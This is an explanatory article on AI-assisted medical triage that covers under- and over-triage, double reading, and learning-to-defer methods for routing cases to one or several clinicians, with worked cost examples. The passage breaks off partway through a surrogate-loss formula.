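# When AI triage should refer a case to several clinicians at once, and how to show that it is safe

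## What are triage, deferral and a safety case?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Its best-known early rule comes from Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated "the most dangerously wounded" first, regardless of rank (Basu, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, 2026). Emergency departments, telephone lines and general practices now sort patients too, and software does a growing part of the work.

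A triage system that uses AI can decide a case itself, hand it to one clinician, or hand it to several. Researchers call handing over the decision "deferral". The methods for choosing between these options come from machine learning, and researchers have tested them mostly on data unrelated to patients. The strongest clinical evidence comes from breast screening, which is quite different from triaging people as they arrive at a hospital.

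### Three settings

In an emergency department a nurse usually does the sorting soon after the patient arrives, on a five-level scale. The usual one in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of the country's emergency departments use, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four questions in order:

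1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is this a high-risk situation, with a patient who may deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress? That is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource (laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous drugs) will the visit take? Many means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate, outside the normal range? Then the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it.

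So levels 3 to 5 are largely a forecast of workload among patients the nurse has already judged stable. ESI doesn't set waiting times, but the Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, does. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) describes five colours with target maximum waits from 0 minutes (red) to 240 minutes (blue). The system's designers chose to err towards urgency, so any single high-risk sign puts the patient in a higher category.

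Triage in primary care is more about directing patients to the right help than judging how much danger they are in. NHS England's *Digitally enabled triage* describes it as working out what kind of support a patient needs, how quickly, and who is best placed to give it. The answer may be a pharmacist, a same-day appointment or advice on self-care, and it may come from a receptionist.

Triage means something different in image screening, where it sorts examinations by how closely they need to be read. Most people screened feel well, and no patients are waiting to be seen. The clinicians who read the images decide whether to recall someone for further tests. The United Kingdom's breast screening programme produces more than 2 million examinations a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

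### Two ways to be wrong

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The largest measurement of both is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. It compared the level each nurse assigned with the care the patient later needed, and counted 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged.

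Two other measures appear in almost every study of triage or screening. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom triage rates as urgent. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom triage rates as non-urgent. Sax and colleagues counted levels 1 and 2 as an urgent rating, and a critical intervention, such as emergency ventilation, as the sign that a patient was truly urgent. They found a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 83.4%. The table applies those rates, rounded, to 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom 100 need a critical intervention.

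| | Needed a critical intervention | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 66 | 150 (over-triage) | 216 |
| Rated not urgent | 34 (under-triage) | 750 | 784 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 66 out of 100 and specificity is 750 out of 900. The 34 missed patients make up 3.4% of everyone who came in, but 34% of those in danger. Either figure could appear in a brochure as "the under-triage rate", so it pays to check the denominator. The 3.3% in the Californian study is a share of all visits. (The study's over-triage figure is higher than the table's because it covers mistakes at every level, including a level 3 patient who turned out to need only one kind of test.)

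When fewer patients are critical, a larger share of urgent ratings are false alarms. If 10 of the 1,000 patients were critical instead of 100, the same two rates would give about 7 correct urgent ratings and 165 mistaken ones. Cancer screening is similar, because cancer is rare and most women who are recalled do not have it.

The Californian figures have two limitations. They cover version 4 of ESI, and the current version 5 words the high-risk question differently, though the Emergency Nurses Association calls the algorithm fundamentally unchanged. The nurses' decisions were also judged in hindsight. Some patients look well on arrival and collapse two hours later, and a second nurse would have missed them too.

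The misses also follow a pattern. Sax and colleagues found that the risk of under-triage was 30% higher among patients on insulin or a sulfonylurea (another diabetes drug), and 18.5% higher among Black patients than among White patients. Such a pattern can help a system choose which cases to pass on for a second opinion. But a second opinion will not help much if the second clinician has the same blind spot as the first.

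### Who decides: four arrangements

People use "AI triage" for at least four different divisions of labour.

With **advice**, the software gives a prediction or an explanation, and a human makes the final decision on every case. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) define AI-assisted decision-making this way in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. AI triage in the English health service also mostly works this way at present. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) report in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* that the tools suggest an urgency and a route, and that staff review the suggestion.

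**Automation.** The software decides alone. The supplier GP Triage (2026) markets a platform that asks patients questions online, determines how urgent each request is and where it should go, and can book the appointment, without a clinician sorting each request. The supplier's description is not evidence that the platform sorts well. Shaw and colleagues found that fully automated triage is not widespread in the health service and that its regulation, safety and liability remain uncertain.

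In **deferral**, the software decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician, following a rule about which cases to keep. The triage tool in the NHS App works in nearly this way. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, published in July 2026, the tool either directs patients to a service itself or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise them. It should reach all users of the app by April 2028. In a first trial at one Sussex practice, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. That is a good sign for access, but it is little evidence of whether the tool sent patients to the right place.

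Triage software can decide how many clinicians look at a case. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In interim results covering 80,033 women, the reading workload was 44.3% lower in the AI group, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

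Studies of advice are the most easily mistaken for evidence about deferral, because both are described as "AI plus clinician". Suppose the software had produced the ratings that missed the 34 patients in the table. If the software only gave advice, a clinician would see all 34 patients and could overrule each rating. With deferral, the clinician would see only the patients the system passed on. If it passed on 10, the other 24 would go home or sit in the waiting room based on the software's rating alone. An experiment in which a clinician saw every case cannot show how often this happens.

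Many advice studies report that people decide better with AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar point out that this often happens simply because the AI was more accurate than the person, who could have improved by copying it every time. They use the word "complementarity" only when human and AI together beat both the human alone and the AI alone. Some studies find complementarity, but others do not.

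Even complementarity under advice would not show that deferral works. Deferral also depends on whether the system can identify which of its own answers are likely to be wrong, and on how well clinicians do on the cases it hands over. Those cases will probably be harder than average, so a clinician's accuracy across all patients is a poor guide to their accuracy on them.

### How medicine already asks several people

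Medicine has long used more than one clinician to assess some cases. In double reading, two clinicians assess the same examination, and a rule settles any disagreement. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers, with a third to arbitrate, as the European standard for mammograms. In the United States, one reader is the norm. Both health systems are wealthy and use similar technology, so this difference suggests that the value of a second reader is not obvious.

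A second reader modestly increases the number of cancers found. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) reports that in part of the Dutch screening programme, a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women screened, and the share of women recalled for tests from 3.0% to 3.6%. So 1,000 extra readings found a little under one extra cancer and led to six more recalls. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* reports a roughly similar gain, about 10% more cancers, and notes that recalls also rise when nobody arbitrates.

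With arbitration, a third reader decides when the first two disagree. (Some services instead hold a consensus meeting, where a group discusses the case.) In English data on 401,682 women from *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women at their first screening and the second 8.86%, but the programme recalled only 7.52% after arbitration. If it had recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, the rate would have been at least 9.57%. The same pairs of opinions can therefore lead to more or fewer recalls, depending on the aggregation rule, which turns several answers into one decision.

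Arbitration is also a simple deferral rule, and it was in use long before anyone trained software to defer cases. Most cases stop at two readers, but if the two disagree, the case goes to a third.

Practice varies between services. Of five British screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), three sent only disagreements to arbitration, while two sent every recall. In four of the five, readers could see each other's opinions. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021) found that a second reader who can see the first reader's opinion tends to agree with it, particularly when the first reader has asked for a recall. Two readings may therefore not amount to two independent opinions.

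In a multidisciplinary tumour board, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and cancer specialists discuss a patient together and agree on a recommendation. English screening units depend on such meetings, and under the *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024), radiologists must attend those where the team discusses screening cases. In double reading, people can separately and quickly answer one narrow question, whether to recall the patient. A tumour board considers an open question, usually what to do next, and each member brings knowledge that the others lack. Its members must all meet at the same time, in person or on a call, which is workable for planning cancer treatment but far too slow for a patient with chest pain.

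### The safety case, and the question

Anyone who wants to use one of these systems with patients will have to show that it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices often require one before they allow a system into service. The argument covers only the stated use and setting, so a good safety case for using software to read mammograms would not show that the same software is safe for sorting patients in an emergency department.

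For a system that can call on several clinicians, the hard part of that argument is establishing when the gain from a second or third opinion outweighs the time, delay and confusion it adds. Clinicians' time costs money. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016) put the cost of each additional cancer found by double reading at twice the average cost of a cancer found by single reading. A mammogram can wait for a third reader, but delay can be deadly for someone with sepsis. Confusion arises when two clinicians give different answers and nobody has settled beforehand whose answer counts. All three drawbacks vary from case to case, and so does the chance that another clinician would notice something the first one missed.

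## How does a system decide to hand a case to a clinician?

The oldest rule for handing over a case does not depend on who will receive it. In 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for abstaining, software should answer only when its best answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

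The fixed penalty for handing over a case is the weak point, because it treats every handover as equally useful. Handing over a patient whom the clinician would also misjudge takes up time without improving the decision. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how well the clinician would do on each case.

### One patient, three options

Suppose software estimates an 8% chance that a patient's case is urgent. Under-triage carries a loss of 50 units, over-triage a loss of 2 and a consultation a loss of 0.5. The clinician has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85.

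| Option | Working | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send to the waiting room | 0.08 × 50 | 4.00 |
| Treat as urgent | 0.92 × 2 | 1.84 |
| Ask the clinician | 0.5 + (0.08 × 0.10 × 50) + (0.92 × 0.15 × 2) | 1.18 |

The last row shows the total penalty for the consultation, the urgent patients the clinician would miss and the non-urgent patients the clinician would rate too high. This total is the lowest in the table, so the system hands the case to the clinician.

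With these costs, asking a clinician is the best option when the chance of urgency is between about 1.8% and 17.9%. Below that range, the expected benefit doesn't justify the consultation. Above it, it is better to rate the patient urgent without asking. The cases worth referring therefore have a chance of urgency well below 50%, the point at which the system is most uncertain.

The answer also depends on the clinician. If sensitivity on patients like this one fell below about 73%, treating them as urgent without asking would be cheaper. That could well happen on the harder cases that a system tends to defer. (A second clinician would add another 0.5, and would have to catch enough of the first one's mistakes to be worth it.)

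Someone has to choose the loss values, and that choice can change the decision. If under-triage carried a loss of 10 units instead of 50, the waiting room would have the lowest expected loss, at 0.80 against 0.86 for asking a clinician.

### How software learns the rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the problem as a single quantity to minimise. Call the information about a case x, the truth y and the expert's answer m. A classifier h gives the software's own answer, and a router r takes the value 0 to keep the case or 1 to defer it. The loss is:

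L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E means the average over all cases. The first product counts the software's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases the software hands over. The second product can also include a penalty for consulting the expert.

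The rule that minimises this loss is simple. Defer when the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the software's chance of being right. (Top-k deferral, which sends a case to the k experts that the router ranks highest, extends the same comparison.)

The rule makes the wrong choice for the patient above, though. "Not urgent" has a 92% chance of being right, and the clinician has an 85.4% chance (0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.85), so the software would keep the case and send the patient to the waiting room, the option with the highest cost in the table. This happens because the loss counts every mistake equally. Mozannar and Sontag's general version replaces each error count with a cost, and with the costs above it defers to the clinician. Many published results on deferral are still plain accuracy figures, which give little indication of whether a system avoids the mistakes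 that matter most.

Software can't learn directly from the loss above, because it jumps between 0 and 1, and the usual training methods need a smooth slope to follow. So Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smooth stand-in, called a surrogate. They give the software one extra output, "defer", next to its ordinary answers, and turn all the outputs into probabilities p that add up to 1. The surrogate for one training case is:

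−log p(y | x) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer | x)

The first term is the standard loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the true answer gets more probability. The second term applies only if the expert got the case right, and it shrinks as "defer" gets more probability. On cases the expert got wrong, only the first term applies, so training pushes the software towards answering the case itself. On cases the expert got right, the two terms compete because the probabilities must add up to 1.

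With enough data, each output becomes proportional to its chance of being right. For the example patient, the three chances are 0.92 ("not urgent"), 0.08 ("urgent") and 0.854 (the clinician). Dividing each by their sum gives 0.50, 0.04 and 0.46. "Not urgent" has the highest output, so the system chooses it, as the error-counting rule would. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the system's choice matches the rule's in general, a property called consistency, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them.

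They also added a weight, α, to the first term on cases the expert got right. A low α makes the software spend less effort on cases the expert can already handle.

### Training together, or adding a router later

Training the classifier and the router together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose a clinician is excellent with one large group of patients, and the classifier is too simple to fit both that group and a smaller one. A classifier trained alone would do badly on both groups, but one trained with the option to defer can fit the smaller group well and leave the rest to the clinician.

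Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points in 200 simulated runs of roughly this kind. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate one 62.3%. Both tests used simulated experts.

When the expert's answers came from real people's labels of the photographs, the gain was smaller, from 95.1% to 96.3%. The joint system also deferred 48% of cases in this test, against 21% for the separate one, so some of its advantage may come from consulting a person more often.

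Hospitals can rarely use joint training, because they buy a finished product that regulation or the supplier's rights may forbid them to change. They can instead leave the product alone and train a separate router that uses only its output. This gives up the specialisation, but it makes an expert's departure easier to handle, which accuracy comparisons don't measure. A jointly trained model learns less about the cases its expert is good at, so it could do badly when that expert leaves, whereas a separate router is much easier to retrain.

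Neither method guarantees that the combination treats groups fairly. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on detecting offensive tweets, using a simulated expert who was about equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The gap in false-alarm rates between the two groups was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert. For the separately trained combination it was 0.449, about twice the classifier's gap.

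### CoDoC, step by step

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) is a router for finished medical models. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, after a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Its results are dated because the diagnostic models behind them are from 2022 or earlier, but the method is still a clear example of how to add deferral to a product that no one is allowed to change.

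1. The router receives one number per case, the diagnostic model's confidence score. It gets neither the image nor the patient's details.
2. It learns from a set of past cases. For each one it has the score, the truth (from a biopsy or laboratory test) and what the clinicians decided at the time.
3. It estimates how the scores are spread in four groups: patients with and without the disease, each split by whether the clinicians were right.
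4. From those four curves it calculates, for every possible score, how much deferring would gain over accepting the model's answer. A setting chosen in advance fixes how to trade sensitivity against specificity.
5. It defers wherever the gain is positive. The points where the gain crosses zero are the ends of the score ranges.

A new case with a score inside one of those ranges goes to clinicians, who read it in the usual way without the model's opinion.

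The third step matters most when there are few past cases. An earlier method searched for the thresholds that worked best on past data, but with a small sample many thresholds do equally well. CoDoC smooths the curves, which leaves one best choice. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the English screening programme, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

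| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

With deferral to double reading, CoDoC matched the clinicians on cancers found, cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and needed a third of the readings. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about a fifth. The one-reader version's sensitivity was 3.2 points lower than that of double reading, or about 13 of the 414 cancers, yet Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate. In their main comparisons, they counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was less than 5 points worse, which is a generous margin for missed cancers.

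The second test was on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, with five commercial products. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of them but gave no useful improvement for the other two. To find out why, the researchers gave the router an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and allowing it up to ten separate score ranges. It still barely improved on those two products. Their scores didn't separate the cases where a radiologist would do better from the cases where one would do worse, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a router.

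The CoDoC study replayed decisions that real clinicians had already made, so Google DeepMind (2023) accurately described CoDoC as a system for "a hypothetical medical setting". Old records can't show how carefully a radiologist reads when the software has referred every case on the list.

### After CoDoC

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) built on this idea with a system that grades liver scarring from CT scans. The system cut the number of cases needing a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

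*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, September 2026) reported a less encouraging result, using 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Software alone was right on 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone on 91.9% and assisted radiologists on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chooses between the software and an unassisted radiologist, also scored 92.0%, no better than the software alone.

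Accuracy rose to 97.5% when Sun and colleagues added a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. That system deferred 38% of decisions. But a router that was given only the finding in question, such as an enlarged heart, did just as well as one that also had the software's output, and adding the image didn't help. The router seems to have learned which findings suit which reader, but not which patients need one. The dataset is small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, so the system couldn't take any individual's strengths into account. Ordinary deferral beat the alternatives on two larger datasets, but the software's answers in those tests were simulated.

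They also found that a simple training loss beat a formal surrogate with consistency guarantees. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which concern unlimited data, because the experiment used only 324 images.

**Guided deferral** also gives the clinician information to help them decide. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a system in which a language model read written reports of spinal scans and estimated the probability of each of three disorders at each level of the lower spine. The model also wrote the best reason for and against the diagnosis. A second estimate came from the model's internal activity. The system sends the clinician the cases with probabilities closest to 50%, along with the written reasons.

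This is close to Chow's rule because it doesn't estimate how well the clinician will do. It also treats both kinds of mistake alike. The example patient, at 8%, would count as a fairly confident case and might never reach a clinician.

Strong, Men and Noble tried the guidance on 20 people, using the 30 most uncertain of 540 predictions. All 20 became more accurate with it. The participants were biomedical researchers with no specialist knowledge of the spine, not clinicians deciding about patients, so specialists might gain less. They also saw the guidance only when they had disagreed with the model, so its appearance alone was a hint that their answer might be wrong.

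**Hierarchical deferral** applies to systems that make many linked decisions about one image. For example, "lung opacity" is a broad finding that includes fluid in the lungs. If software decides separately whether to defer each finding, it can ask a radiologist whether there is any opacity while reporting that fluid is present, which already implies opacity. It can also rule out opacity but ask the radiologist about fluid. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging* that this can happen even when every probability is exactly right.

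Such muddled handovers occurred at rates of 5.0% and 10.7% on two chest X-ray datasets annotated by real radiologists, and at 6.8% and 12.4% on two datasets with simulated experts. The simplest proposed fix is to consider all the findings together and choose the best combination that makes sense as a whole. This eliminated the problem and left accuracy almost unchanged. Emergency triage also involves linked decisions, such as whether a patient is high-risk and why, so a triage system could have the same problem.

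### Hiding doubtful predictions

When an auditor model is used, the clinician decides every case, and the auditor controls whether the clinician sees another model's prediction. This is a way of giving advice rather than deferring cases, but like deferral, it depends on detecting when the software is likely to be wrong.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The software predicted death or a move to intensive care at triage, and whether the patient would return within 30 days at discharge. The study used clinicians' real original decisions but simulated their reactions to the software. It assumed that they accepted a more serious prediction every time for older or sicker patients and 20% of the time for others,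 and that they never accepted a less serious one.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome ranks above one who didn't. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Clinician alone | Software alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
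| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, hiding doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinician alone but worse results than showing every prediction. The software performed better than the clinicians there, so hiding its output mostly removed good advice. At discharge, the clinicians performed better than the software, and showing them every prediction lowered their performance to about the software's level. Hiding the doubtful predictions prevented most of that decline in Boston, and at Vanderbilt it gave slightly better results than the clinicians alone.

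The triage figures probably make the software look better than it is. If a nurse rated someone urgent and quick treatment kept them out of intensive care, the nurse's rating appears as an error in the records. The simulated clinicians also never changed their habits, whereas real ones might learn that any prediction they see has passed a check, and start to trust it more. Brown and colleagues warn that if the software then got worse and nobody updated the auditor, clinicians would follow bad predictions more readily than before.

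### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules depend on the software's probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the patients it rates at 8% turn out to be urgent. Suppose the example patient really has an 8% chance of being urgent, but the software estimates 1%. It then calculates an expected loss of 0.50 for the waiting room and 0.85 for a consultation, so it sends the patient to the waiting room. At the true probability of 8%, the expected loss is 4.00 for the waiting room and 1.18 for a consultation.

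Good calibration on average doesn't prevent this. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 patients a 1% chance of being urgent. The true chance is 0.2% for 900 of them and 8% for the other 100, who might be people whose diabetes drugs mask the usual signs. About ten of the 1,000 will be urgent, as predicted, but about eight of those will be in the group of 100, none of whom will see a clinician.

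Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that models predicting 25 conditions in intensive care patients were often confident when wrong and unsure when right, especially about rarer conditions. Deferring the least certain cases should improve a model's performance on the rest, but the main model's AUC fell from 0.739 over all cases to 0.705 over the cases it kept, averaged across different rates of deferral.

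Rescaling all the confidence scores by one factor, a standard correction, did not change that figure because it leaves the cases in the same order from least to most certain. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure to 0.764, even though the average calibration error rose from 2.08 to 4.88. Choosing the model with the lower average calibration error would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for deferral. The study measured only the answers the models kept and included no clinicians, real or simulated.

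A referral rule can stop working when the patients change. A score that corresponds to a 1% probability in one hospital may correspond to 3% in another with older patients, and at 3% the example system should refer the case to a clinician. Clinicians also differ between hospitals, so both sides of the comparison between system and clinician can change at once.

When Dvijotham and colleagues took their mammogram model from Britain to an American screening centre it had no data from, its accuracy fell. They then retrained only the router, using 8,783 local examinations. The model and retrained router together beat both the local readers and the model alone, with 55% fewer human readings. The researchers also report gains over both after tuning on as few as 40 local cases. These results are good evidence for retraining a router at each new site, but they don't show that a router works there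 without retraining.

Retraining also gets harder after deployment. CoDoC was trained on cases that clinicians had read regardless of whether the software would have deferred them. Once the system is running, clinicians read only the deferred cases, so there is no data on how they would have done on the rest. To keep its router up to date, a service would have to continue sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the software would otherwise have handled alone.

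## How does a system pick several clinicians for one case?

The routers described so far could send a case to only one place, either a single clinician or a fixed arrangement such as double reading. Most hospitals have more options. A patient with chest pain could see the triage nurse, an emergency physician or a cardiologist, or two of them at once. Some routers choose the single best expert, and others choose a group.

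All the evidence on these methods comes from machine learning research. Most of the "experts" are simulations or other models, and none of the tests involved clinicians making decisions about patients.

### Choosing one expert from many

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended Mozannar and Sontag's method to any number of experts. The router r now takes the value 0 to keep a case, or the number j of the expert who should decide it. If mⱼ is expert j's answer, the loss is:

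L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + Σⱼ 1{mⱼ ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = j} ]

Only one decision-maker handles each case, so only one term can apply to it. The best rule gives the case to whoever is most likely to be right, either the software or one of the experts.

The training loss changes just as little. The software gets one "defer" output per expert instead of a single one, and the surrogate for one case becomes:

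−log p(y | x) − Σⱼ 1{mⱼ = y} · log p(defer to j | x)

Training pushes probability towards the output for every expert who got the case right. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) uses the same construction, in which each expert is an extra label the classifier can choose. Researchers often add a consultation fee for each expert, so that a slightly worse but much cheaper expert can be chosen. This is still a standard setup. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for example, the router either uses its own prediction or pays a fee to use one expert's answer.

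The surrogate above has a weakness that grows with the number of experts. Its outputs must add up to 1, so the system estimates each expert's chance of being right by dividing that expert's output by what remains after subtracting all the "defer" outputs from 1. Suppose there are ten clinicians, each with a 90% chance of being right. Each should get an output of 0.09, which leaves 0.10, and 0.09 ÷ 0.10 gives 90%. If training makes each output about 2% too high, at 0.092, the remainder falls to 0.08 and the estimate rises to 115%.

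Verma and colleagues also proposed a "one-vs-all" loss, which estimates each expert's chance of being correct separately and always gives a figure between 0 and 100%. They tested both losses on photographs of skin lesions, with two to ten simulated experts. The one-vs-all system never did worse than the classifier alone, but the system with shared outputs sometimes did.

### Choosing a group

In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi trained a router that gives every expert a weight for each case, and counts the software as one of the experts. The system takes a weighted vote. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is yes if the experts who say yes have a total weight above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make this combined answer as accurate as possible.

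Asking every expert would be expensive, so the method has two controls. The first is a fee for each expert, which lowers the experts' weights during training. The second is a limit of k experts per case, whom the system draws at random in proportion to their weights. It could also take the k experts with the largest weights.

Keswani and colleagues had mixed results. In a test on about 25,000 tweets, with 20 simulated experts who were each biased against one of two dialects, panels of five were 92% accurate, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. An older method for assigning work to crowdworkers reached 96%. Their system beat that only when it was also trained to keep errors low in whichever dialect group was doing worse, which raised its accuracy to 98%. They also report beating their baselines on labels from real crowdworkers.

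Verma and colleagues took another approach, based on conformal inference, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Here the set contains experts, and the aim is for it to include the best expert for the case at least 90% of the time, say. In the simplest version:

1. The router estimates each expert's chance of being right and sorts the experts from best to worst.
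2. It adds experts to the panel in that order and keeps a running total of their estimated chances.
3. It stops when the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using past cases.

The first version chose panels that were far too large, because several experts can be right about the same case, which makes it hard to tell who is best. A second version adds a correction, so that it in effect invites every expert whose own estimated chance of being right is above a cut-off. Its panels were nearly the right size.

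A test on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten simulated experts compared a flexible panel, which decided by majority vote, with a fixed panel of the five highest-ranked experts. When only one or two of the ten were sure to know the answer, the flexible panel was right about 90% of the time and the fixed panel less than 80%. With three or more such experts, the two did equally well, since three votes are a majority of five.

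This is good evidence against always asking the same number of people. But the guarantee only covers whether the best expert is on the panel, and the others can still outvote that expert. The method also doesn't account for the time or expense of each extra opinion. Verma and colleagues designed it for situations where, unlike in a busy emergency department, asking one more expert adds almost no time or expense, such as when the same message goes to several people at once.

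### Was top-k deferral the first?

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* as the first framework for top-k deferral and state that existing methods "are limited to single-expert deferral". The ICLR 2026 conference abstract repeats both claims.

The second claim is wrong. Keswani and colleagues had already deferred to panels with a size limit and consultation fees, and mentioned taking the k largest weights. Verma and colleagues had already let the number of experts vary from case to case. Montreuil and colleagues cite both papers, but only as work on deferring to a single expert.

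A narrower claim does hold up. Neither earlier method came with a proof that training leads to the best possible panel of a given size, and Montreuil and colleagues supply one, for a particular definition of "best". They also show that one trained router can serve for every panel size. (The same group's *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) makes the more modest claim of being the first to do this while training the classifier and router together.)

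### How top-k deferral works

The method starts by giving every option a cost. An option can be an expert or one of the software's own answers. For option j, the cost on one case is:

μⱼ = αⱼ · (error of j's answer) + βⱼ

Here βⱼ is the consultation fee and αⱼ is the weight given to an error. The software's own answers usually have no fee. The error can be any non-negative measure, so a hospital could penalize under-triage more than over-triage. In their classification tests, Montreuil and colleagues count every wrong answer equally.

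The example patient from the previous section has an 8% chance of being urgent, and the losses are 50 for under-triage and 2 for over-triage. This time, three clinicians are available, including a nurse with the same accuracy and fee as the clinician in the earlier example.

| Option | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| General practitioner | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
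| Emergency physician | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.38 |
| Software: "urgent" | – | – | 0 | 1.84 |
| Software: "not urgent" | – | – | 0 | 4.00 |

The emergency physician is the most accurate of the three but ranks third because of a higher fee. With k = 1, the case goes to the nurse, and with k = 2, it goes to the nurse and the general practitioner.

The loss for a panel S is the sum of its members' costs:

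L(S) = Σ μⱼ, over every j in S

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the best panel of size k consists of the k options with the lowest individual expected costs. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each member adds a fixed amount to the panel's expected cost, whoever else is on it. If a panel included the emergency physician but not the general practitioner, swapping them would lower the total by 0.10. Such swaps remain possible until the panel consists of those k options.

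This sum is an odd way to judge a panel. If two members are right and one is wrong, a majority vote gives the right answer, but the loss still counts the one mistake. If all three are wrong, the patient suffers one wrong decision, but the loss counts three. Adding a member never lowers the total, so the loss can't be used to decide whether a second opinion is worth having, and someone has to choose k in advance.

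### One ranking for every panel size

As with single-expert deferral, software can't learn directly from this loss and needs a smooth surrogate. The router gives each option j a probability p(j | x), and a common version of the surrogate for one training case is:

−Σⱼ (Σ_{i≠j} μᵢ) · log p(j | x)

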